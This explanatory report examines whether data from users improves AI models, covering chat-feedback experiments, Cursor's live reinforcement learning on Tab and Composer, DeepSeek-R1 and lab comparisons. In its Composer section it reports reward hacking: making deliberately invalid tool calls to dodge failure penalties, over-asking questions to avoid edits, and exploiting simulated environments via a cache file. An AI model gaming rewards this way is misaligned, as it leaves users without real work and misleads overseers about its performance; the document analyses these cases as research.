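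Reading a customer's reaction accurately doesn't help if the customer is wrong about whether the assistant succeeded. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking correctly, so they sincerely thanked it even when it had failed. About 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as successes were failures. After training on the accepted conversations, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on verified successes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the mislabeled failures probably explain only part of the decline.

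Across 97 of the shopping runs, those that learned from a higher share of failures generally ended with lower scores. This is partly because a model that has stopped buying things produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence because the runs started at a similar level. Seven of the 20 runs judged from reactions learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted any examples.

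Larger models may be less fragile. Kongsilp's users were also all simulated, which can make learning from feedback look easier than it is. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether feedback was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on. The feedback met this standard in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks from real logs. The gap was almost as large when the two groups were matched by type of task.

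Some of the most impressive results in this research come from simulated users. Jin and colleagues raised average scores on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 with feedback from programs that pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted a model to the writing preferences of one user, played by another language model that always responded according to fixed preferences. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers over 85% of the time.

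### Better models or a better fit to one test?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment that compares user data with a realistic alternative. The researchers gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere the same amount of training. Chatbot Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of examples in instruction following, maths, code and several languages.

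They then compared the models with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Additional Arena data more than doubled the win rate, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and may reflect overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of one test.

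There are good reasons to suspect this. ArenaHard's requests come from the same site as the training data, and Arena users often repeat themselves. Of the requests that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena's users also have unusual interests. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

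But MMLU is a poor test of whether the model improved beyond Arena. A model could become much better at writing emails or explaining code without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly, so a flat MMLU score doesn't show that the improvement was confined to Arena. A better test would use requests that people made to a different chatbot. If the Arena-trained model also did better on those requests, it would have learned something general about what people ask for and how they want it answered. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of the users' requests from the value of the answers used in training.

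A company with its own chatbot may want a model that closely fits its users. Training on its logs could help with its most common kinds of requests, even if scores on a general benchmark don't improve. The experiment therefore supports the claim that interaction data helps a product serve its existing users, but it is much weaker evidence that the data makes a model more capable in general.

### Feedback that should not apply to everyone

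Much of what users ask for reflects personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is clear and easy to act on, but a model that learned to apply it to everyone would give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash decide which complaints in real conversations should affect answers to everyone, and it picked 47.9% of them. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions.

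Li and colleagues get a lower figure with a stricter definition. They split each message into separate points and ask, for each one, whether an answer could fully meet the original request without that point. Correcting a false statement is necessary, adding an analogy from cooking is optional, and an unrelated request for a poem is unusable. In real logs, their model classed about 19% of the points as necessary, 43% as optional and 38% as unusable, so fewer than a third of the usable points belonged in everyone's answers.

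The method trains the model's default behaviour only on the necessary points, and a separate add-on learns from the optional ones. The add-on takes a request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. For Ministral3-14B, the default training raised the IFEval score by 1.4 points and the add-on raised it by another 2.4.

When Li and colleagues trained the optional points into the default behaviour instead, the model scored 67.6 on IFEval, compared with 69.7 for the full method. It scored 67.3 when they discarded the optional points, so applying them to everyone made almost no difference. Leaving out the training examples of good answers that needed no change did more harm, lowering the score to 57.6, well below the model's starting score.

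Users also disagree about style. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues' model inferred that 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could understand, while 50% preferred long answers and 36% short ones. A model with one default style, trained on everyone's complaints, would tend to suit the larger group, even with more logs. Jin and colleagues instead gave the reward model a summary of each user's past chats. In their test of how well answers suited a particular user, this raised the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

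A chatbot might remember that one person likes vegan recipes, which Hagiu and Wright call learning within one user. This helps a company keep that customer but not win new ones. Chat logs therefore help attract new users mainly through the smaller share of feedback about mistakes that everyone would want fixed.

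## What happened when a coding product retrained its model on live use?

Most of the experiments on chat logs trained small models on old records. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has repeatedly retrained the model in a commercial product on data from live use and released the new version, sometimes several times a day. Its published results suggest modest gains, but its engineers found that their models learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

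### Training autocomplete on what people accept

Cursor first used live training on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

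0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if people will accept it more than 25% of the time. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, which implies that people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model showed 100 suggestions and people accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and people would still accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. Fewer interruptions make it easier to concentrate, but they don't mean that Tab was writing more of the code.

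A perfect filter that hid 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of which people would have rejected, would raise the acceptance rate by 27%. No real filter is that accurate, so the new model probably also made some better suggestions, or switched to easier ones. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance but came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then began to measure how much of the accepted text stayed in the code as well. Cursor did not publish that figure for Tab.

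### Why live training needs fresh data

To train Tab, Cursor used a form of reinforcement learning called a policy gradient method. The direction in which to change the weights is the average of

R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s),

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, and π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise log π(a|s) fastest. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the other way.

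On-policy data matters because the average has to be over suggestions from the current model. Suppose Tab keeps suggesting an outdated function and users reject it a thousand times. Training soon makes the suggestion rare. If Cursor kept training on the same thousand rejections, it would keep lowering the probability of a suggestion the model hardly ever makes, and would learn nothing about what the model now suggests instead. Reweighting the old records, as engineers do with recommender logs, can only partly make up for the missing data.

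Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users before it could take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Live use also gives the model only one attempt at each request. In simulated training, a developer can run the same task 16 or 128 times and reward the attempts that did better than average. With a single attempt, failure on a nearly impossible task looks much like failure on an easy one, so the developer needs far more data to see what helped.

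RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce Tab's training, in which the model makes one suggestion per request. The team had too few real users, so it had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rate the suggestions from 0 to 10. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9, overtaking a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series, which scored 6.5. This result supports the training method but is little evidence of the value of real users, because a model supplied the ratings. The trained model may also have learned to suit DeepSeek's rating habits, because DeepSeek supplied both the training ratings and the test scores.

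### A new version of Composer every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that can read files, edit code and run commands to complete a task. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of this interaction data into reward signals.
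3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become noticeably worse at anything important.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users who let the editor choose their model.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data comes from the version being trained. Even then, the reward is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

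In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a share of 80% of edits staying in the code would rise to about 82%, and users who had sent 100 dissatisfied messages would send about 97.

These improvements are small, though small improvements add up in a tool that people use all day. They are hard to judge more precisely because Cursor doesn't report confidence intervals, starting levels, the number of users, the length of the test or how many five-hour cycles the gains took. With so much traffic, chance may explain little of the gains, but outsiders can't check.

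The choice of measures is a bigger weakness, as it was with Copilot's acceptance rate. Cursor rewards Composer partly for its edits and for how users respond to them, so the first two results are probably close to what Cursor trained the model to improve. A review by programmers who didn't know which version wrote the code would be more convincing.

Cursor also did not publish a comparison with a model that received the same amount of extra simulated training. The fall in latency is the largest of the three changes, and a developer can probably achieve much of it without users. When Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2, in simulation, it added a penalty for using more tokens and tool calls. The penalty for each extra step is larger on a short task than on a long one, which teaches the model to finish easy tasks quickly.

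### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing.

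If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, a proper attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call gets no penalty because the example is removed from training. Training then makes proper attempts at these tasks less likely, so broken calls can become more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but this process could produce them even if the model had nothing like a plan. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

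The second case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. A good programmer does this if a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise Composer for asking too often. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply until Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the reward.

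Tab's reward has a similar feature, since showing nothing earns 0 and is the best choice when a suggestion would probably be wrong. That is fine for autocomplete, because the programmer can keep typing. But an agent asked to fix a bug is not much use if it avoids every difficult edit.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done, so they will object if the model doesn't do it. Cursor can then use each hack to find and fix the flaw in the reward.

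Some evidence supports this. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said that the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks that work only there. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports a later example. In some simulated tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it, and in one case Composer 2.5 worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. When a real user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code to recover.

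But Jackson and colleagues argue that increasing the reward leads to a better model on the condition that the reward "truly captures what users want". In both of Composer's hacks it didn't, so their argument assumes the problem is already solved. People whose agent kept asking questions were presumably annoyed, yet the reward still favoured the questions. Engineers caught the behaviour by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Cursor also used monitoring tools to find the tricks in simulated tasks, so in both settings someone had to look at more than the reward.

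Users also can't object to what they don't notice, so live use is a decent check on unhelpful behaviour but a poor one on hidden defects. Users will soon notice an agent that won't write code, but a security flaw may stay hidden for months, long after Cursor has counted the edit as a success because the user kept it. Similarly, the simulated customers thanked an assistant for changing a booking when it had failed to do so.

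### What the rest of the training contributed

Live training is a small part of how Cursor builds its models. The company built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with weights that anyone can download. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, where the model had the same tools as the agent in the real product. Most of the reward depended on the quality of the solution, with smaller rewards and penalties for things like coding style, communication and unfinished to-do lists.

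The table gives scores from Cursor's own tests. CursorBench uses tasks from the company's engineers, while the other two benchmarks are public.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points more than Kimi on CursorBench, which Cursor credits to the additional pretraining and the simulated tasks. Benchmark points can't be converted into a percentage of edits that stay in the code, but this gain looks much larger than the one from live training. Some of the gain comes from learning to use Cursor's tools. With Moonshot's own tools, Kimi scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2.

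For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor kept the same Kimi base and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which it could check automatically by running tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model scored 63 on an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 in their makers' own coding tools. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus cost $4.14 at its highest setting.

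In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano gave two reasons for not relying on live training alone. Expensive chips sit idle while the company waits for feedback, and live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the training infrastructure, called the live stage "the cherry on top". He added that a failed attempt in live training gives a real person a bad result, while one in a simulation only wastes computing time.

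This limits the data network effect. A new rival can't use live feedback to get started, but it can download an open-weight model and build simulated tasks from public GitHub code, as Cursor did. Live feedback could still help the leading company stay ahead.

Cursor's interaction data may be more useful as training text than as a source of rewards. For Grok 4.5, which it released with SpaceXAI in July 2026, Cursor used trillions of tokens of data from its product, including exchanges between developers and agents, according to its *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Some of this data probably went into Composer 2 as well. Cassano agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that access to so much code in use made Cursor's large additional pretraining possible. The 25-point gain therefore doesn't cleanly measure what a company can do without users. Cursor hasn't published a version of either model trained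 without the interaction data, so outsiders can't tell how much it added.

### When a task takes hours

Coding is unusually well suited to learning from live use. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the programmer can often run the code to see whether it works. Keeping an edit also has consequences for the user, whereas someone can give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up without relying on it.

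The same features make user data easier to replace. Because a computer can run code and check the result, developers can build realistic simulated tasks more easily than in most other fields. But Cursor finds the user much harder to simulate than the computer, so live data is likely to help most with skills that depend on the user, such as interpreting a vague request or knowing when to ask a question.

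Longer tasks reduce the amount of feedback. Suppose a programmer used to judge 20 short edits a day and now judges one finished piece of work. If each judgment is equally noisy, the day's average is about 4.5 times (√20) as uncertain. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be clearer because the user sees a complete result. It would have to be much clearer to make up for the smaller number of judgments.

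Feedback also gets older as tasks get longer. If a task takes ten hours and Cursor updates the model every five, the user will be judging a version that is two updates out of date. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen its cycle for this reason.

It also becomes harder to tell which step caused the result. An agent may call hundreds of tools, and a single verdict at the end is almost no help in finding one bad call in the middle. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. It then used self-distillation, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with users' complaints, but Cursor's hints don't have to come from users.

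In September 2026 the company launched Projects, in which one agent coordinates thousands of others and keeps track of work over months (Robbins and Lindh, *Introducing Projects*). A user can't inspect most of what those agents do, so approval of the final product is weak evidence about any one agent's work. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning with more emphasis on problems that take many hours, and doesn't mention live feedback. Cursor may still be using live feedback, but a model can't learn much from a five-hour loop about work that takes months to judge.

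## Can models advance without data from their users?

A developer can improve a model without data from its users if it has another way to tell good answers from bad ones. Computers can check answers in mathematics and much of programming, and training on such answers has greatly improved models' reasoning. The companies with the most users also have no clear lead over their rivals, but this evidence is weakened by the many other differences between the companies.

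### Other sources of a training signal

A program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run the model's code on a set of test cases, or check each step of a proof written in a formal language. Researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. Each extra attempt takes only computing time, and the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer. The developer still needs problems, but it can make many from existing material, as Cursor did by deleting features from working programs.

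When no program can check the answers, developers pay experts to write example answers, compare the model's attempts, or set tasks and a marking scheme. This work is slow to collect. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes working with 14 specialised suppliers to produce 206 test tasks in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. A training set would need far more tasks. Companies can also pay people to act as ordinary users. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI paid about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its release.

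Simulated users are cheaper. A language model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as moving a flight to Tuesday, and a program checks the booking. But Li and colleagues found that simulated users give much clearer feedback than real ones.

A developer can also train on a stronger model's answers, a form of distillation, or use the stronger model as a judge. This may still depend on user data indirectly, because the stronger model could have been trained on data from its own users. If so, the developer gets some of the benefit of that data without having to attract those users.

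### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

The best-known example of learning from checkable answers is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model trained to predict text from web pages and e-books. They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human-written examples of reasoning through a problem.

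R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for reaching the right result and for following the required format, and the training method then compared it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Ignoring the format reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

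If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model has no difference between them to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one success in a group of 16 only about 15% of the time. This limits synthetic tasks in practice, because they have to get harder as the model improves, but not so hard that it always fails. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor made many more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 mainly to give the model harder work.

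Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It wrote about 5.3 million answers, and no user rated any of them. It also began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. The text it was first trained on contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, so the later training probably strengthened weak abilities it already had.

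R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added training on thousands of examples that were easier to read and on a mixture of reasoning and general tasks, followed by a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The table shows how the scores changed. Codeforces is a programming contest, IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and an AI judge scores the last two tests.

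| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before its last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on problems with checkable answers gave R1-Zero almost all of R1's ability at competition maths, but did much less to make it a good assistant. That required judgments of helpfulness, and DeepSeek got most of those from its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 compared pairs of answers, and the company trained a reward model on 66,000 of these comparisons. The questions came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data, so DeepSeek did use some interaction data, but only the users' requests.

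The ArenaHard score may overstate R1's ability. V3 judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so R1 may partly have learned to produce answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it avoided learned reward models when training on maths and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, for which they relied on human-made examples and a short period of reinforcement learning. R1 also improved little over V3 at software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

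### Checkable rewards in 2026

The method is now used on mathematics well beyond school competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This doesn't separate the effect of checkable rewards from that of a better starting model, but both can improve without records of what customers do.

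The checks fall short in programming, because a test can establish that code works, but a programmer may still reject it for being hard to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark, therefore scores a change to a real program by whether the program's maintainers would accept it. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 46%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42%. Both scores are far below the 98% in mathematics, although scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

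### Do the companies with the most users have the best models?

If chat volume drove capability, OpenAI should be far ahead. Brockman said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had about a billion users and that perhaps a third of the US population used it every week.

Anthropic has far fewer consumer users than OpenAI, but its models have ranked just ahead of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and GPT-6 Astra second. After a revision of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to an Anthropic model in November.

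Google and Meta reach billions of people through their other products. In the September ranking, Meta was third among the labs and Google was seventh, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI. By mid-November, Google had risen to third with Gemini 4 Carbon. The October revision may explain part of that rise, but Google's user base can't have changed enough in ten weeks to explain much of it.

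OpenAI's leaders describe their difficulties in terms of research and product choices. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that "on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Brockman granted some truth to the view that OpenAI had been late to agents. He also told Stratechery that chat is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", since someone who uses a chatbot in place of a search engine may not notice that the model has improved. Such conversations probably also contain little that would help train a better model.

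The history of GPT-4 supports this view. Brockman recalled that OpenAI finished training it around August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and that he knew at once it would change the world. So OpenAI made that advance without any ChatGPT conversations. But it did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, so it had time to use some of those conversations in later adjustments.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a second comparison. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, these models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after that model's release. The open models were catching up while ChatGPT was collecting more conversations than any of their developers could.

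Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to proprietary ones since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a public proprietary model had reached the same score as each open release. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at about four months.

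Open-weight models do worse on tests that are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that they lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to tests that are private or have hidden answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek is now a much weaker example of a lab keeping up with the leaders than it was in January 2025.

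### What else differs between the companies

These comparisons are unconvincing because the companies differ in more than their users. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, a scale that few companies can afford. Skilled researchers also matter, and a bad decision about pretraining can set a company back however many conversations it holds. OpenAI's user data could be quite valuable and still not make up for such a mistake.

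The leading closed labs have more computing power than the open-weight labs, as well as more users. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is surprised that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, given the difference in computing power. If computing power explains part of the four-month lead, user data can explain only the small part that remains.

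But distillation could be hiding a larger effect of user data. If an open-weight lab trains on the outputs of a model that learned from millions of users, the gap will look small even though the user data was useful. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data when pretraining V3, but that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Lambert thinks that distillation helps Chinese labs but is "not a panacea" and won't decide the balance between open and closed models. Moonshot and DeepSeek also have their own chatbots, so their models only show what a company can do with fewer users.

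The type of use may matter more than the number of users. Coding sessions give AI developers quick and fairly clear feedback, whereas a question about a recipe gives them much less to learn from. Anthropic's Claude Code became a leading tool for programmers, and Anthropic's models are particularly good at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but a lower one on software engineering (164 to 167). In November, Kan and colleagues also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

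One would expect this if coding sessions taught a model more than chat did, or if Anthropic had concentrated on programming and developers had then chosen the better product. Only Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations, by training a version of Claude without data from the coding sessions.

Much of the data that looks most useful is unavailable for training because Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on most business customers' data by default. At OpenAI, business revenue overtook consumer revenue in July 2026, according to eWeek. Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, but revenue is a poor guide to how much work a company can train on.

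### Experience without customers

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the most ambitious case that AI needs to learn from interaction. They argue that imitating people can't take a model far beyond what people already know, and that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Any fixed method of making synthetic data will also fall behind as the model improves, for much the same reason that a fixed set of problems stopped being useful in the R1 calculation. An agent that acts and observes the results doesn't run out of useful data, because it gets into new situations as it improves.

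Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million using a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement. An expert who compares two diet plans judges them before anyone has followed either, so a model trained on the expert's choices can't discover a plan that works better than the expert expects. Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which measure what happens after an action, such as a student's exam results, a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material.

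A company does not necessarily need customers for its models to learn from experience. AlphaProof gained its experience from a proof checker, and a laboratory can test its own materials. The two ideas overlap only where the consequences happen to a person. Silver and Sutton give the example of a user reporting whether a cake was tasty, which no proof checker or compiler can determine. A developer could pay people to bake cakes, but paying thousands of students to use a tutoring program until their exams would be slow and expensive. A company with millions of students could get the results for much less money, if the students agreed to share them.

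Ordinary chat logs contain little of this information. Someone who gives a recipe a thumbs-up has usually not baked it yet, so the rating is also a prejudgement. A message the next day saying that the cake sank is much better evidence. The argument therefore supports using agents that stay with a task long enough to see the result, but gives little support to collecting more short chats.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could set a goal such as getting fitter, and that a reward function could combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct how the function combines them. A small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of learning from measurements, so this method may not favour the company with the most users. Silver and Sutton only sketch the method and report no experiment that tests it.

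A narrower objection is that simulations leave out the user. Cursor found users much harder to simulate than the computer. Lambert writes in Interconnects that agents in real jobs are the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate, possibly by training directly on user feedback. Brockman calls ChatGPT's billion users an investment that will help make later models possible.

Current scores give this prediction limited support. If feedback from working programmers were the main reason for the closed labs' lead, the lead should be largest in coding. In Artificial Analysis's October results, the best open-weight model was 18 points behind on FrontierCode, but Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. It was furthest behind on tests of academic knowledge and reasoning (31 points) and scientific research tasks (29 points). Points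 on different tests aren't equivalent, and some scientists use agents at work. Still, a shortage of feedback from ordinary users is unlikely to explain most of a gap in academic knowledge, and differences in pretraining are a more plausible explanation.

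## How much does alignment depend on feedback from deployment?

Alignment may depend on users more than mathematical ability does, because a program can check a proof but can't check whether advice about a divorce was good for the person who asked. How much it depends on them differs between four parts of the work: deciding how a model should behave, training it to behave that way, finding the cases where it doesn't, and testing new versions under realistic conditions. Developers have managed to set a standard and train models towards it with few or no ratings from users, but they have found it much harder to find failures or build realistic tests without records of real use.

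### Who sets the standard

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that they had aligned it to the preferences of a small, specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons between answers. The contractors were judging answers to other people's requests, so they had to guess what each person wanted from the prompt alone.

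OpenAI and Anthropic have since put their standards in writing, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a document it calls a constitution. Users' thumbs-up ratings don't change either document, but training on them can pull a model away from the written standards. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

A company can still learn from use what its standard needs to cover. After that episode, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. OpenAI's staff could probably have guessed that some people would do this, but not how many. To find out, they needed to know what people were asking, and ratings of the answers would have added little. They still had to decide what good personal advice looks like.

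### Contractors' labels on users' requests

Users gave none of the ratings used to train InstructGPT, though it is often cited as proof that alignment needs human feedback. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last stage, the model answered 31,000 further prompts, and OpenAI trained it using the reward model's scores.

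Contractors wrote about 11,300 of the 13,000 prompts in the first stage of InstructGPT's training, but users supplied most of the other prompts, including all of those in the last stage. Users had typed theirs into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a notice said that OpenAI might train on them. GPT-3's users rarely phrased their requests as instructions, so contractors had to write the prompts for the earliest InstructGPT models, and users' prompts were added only later.

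Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). InstructGPT models did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

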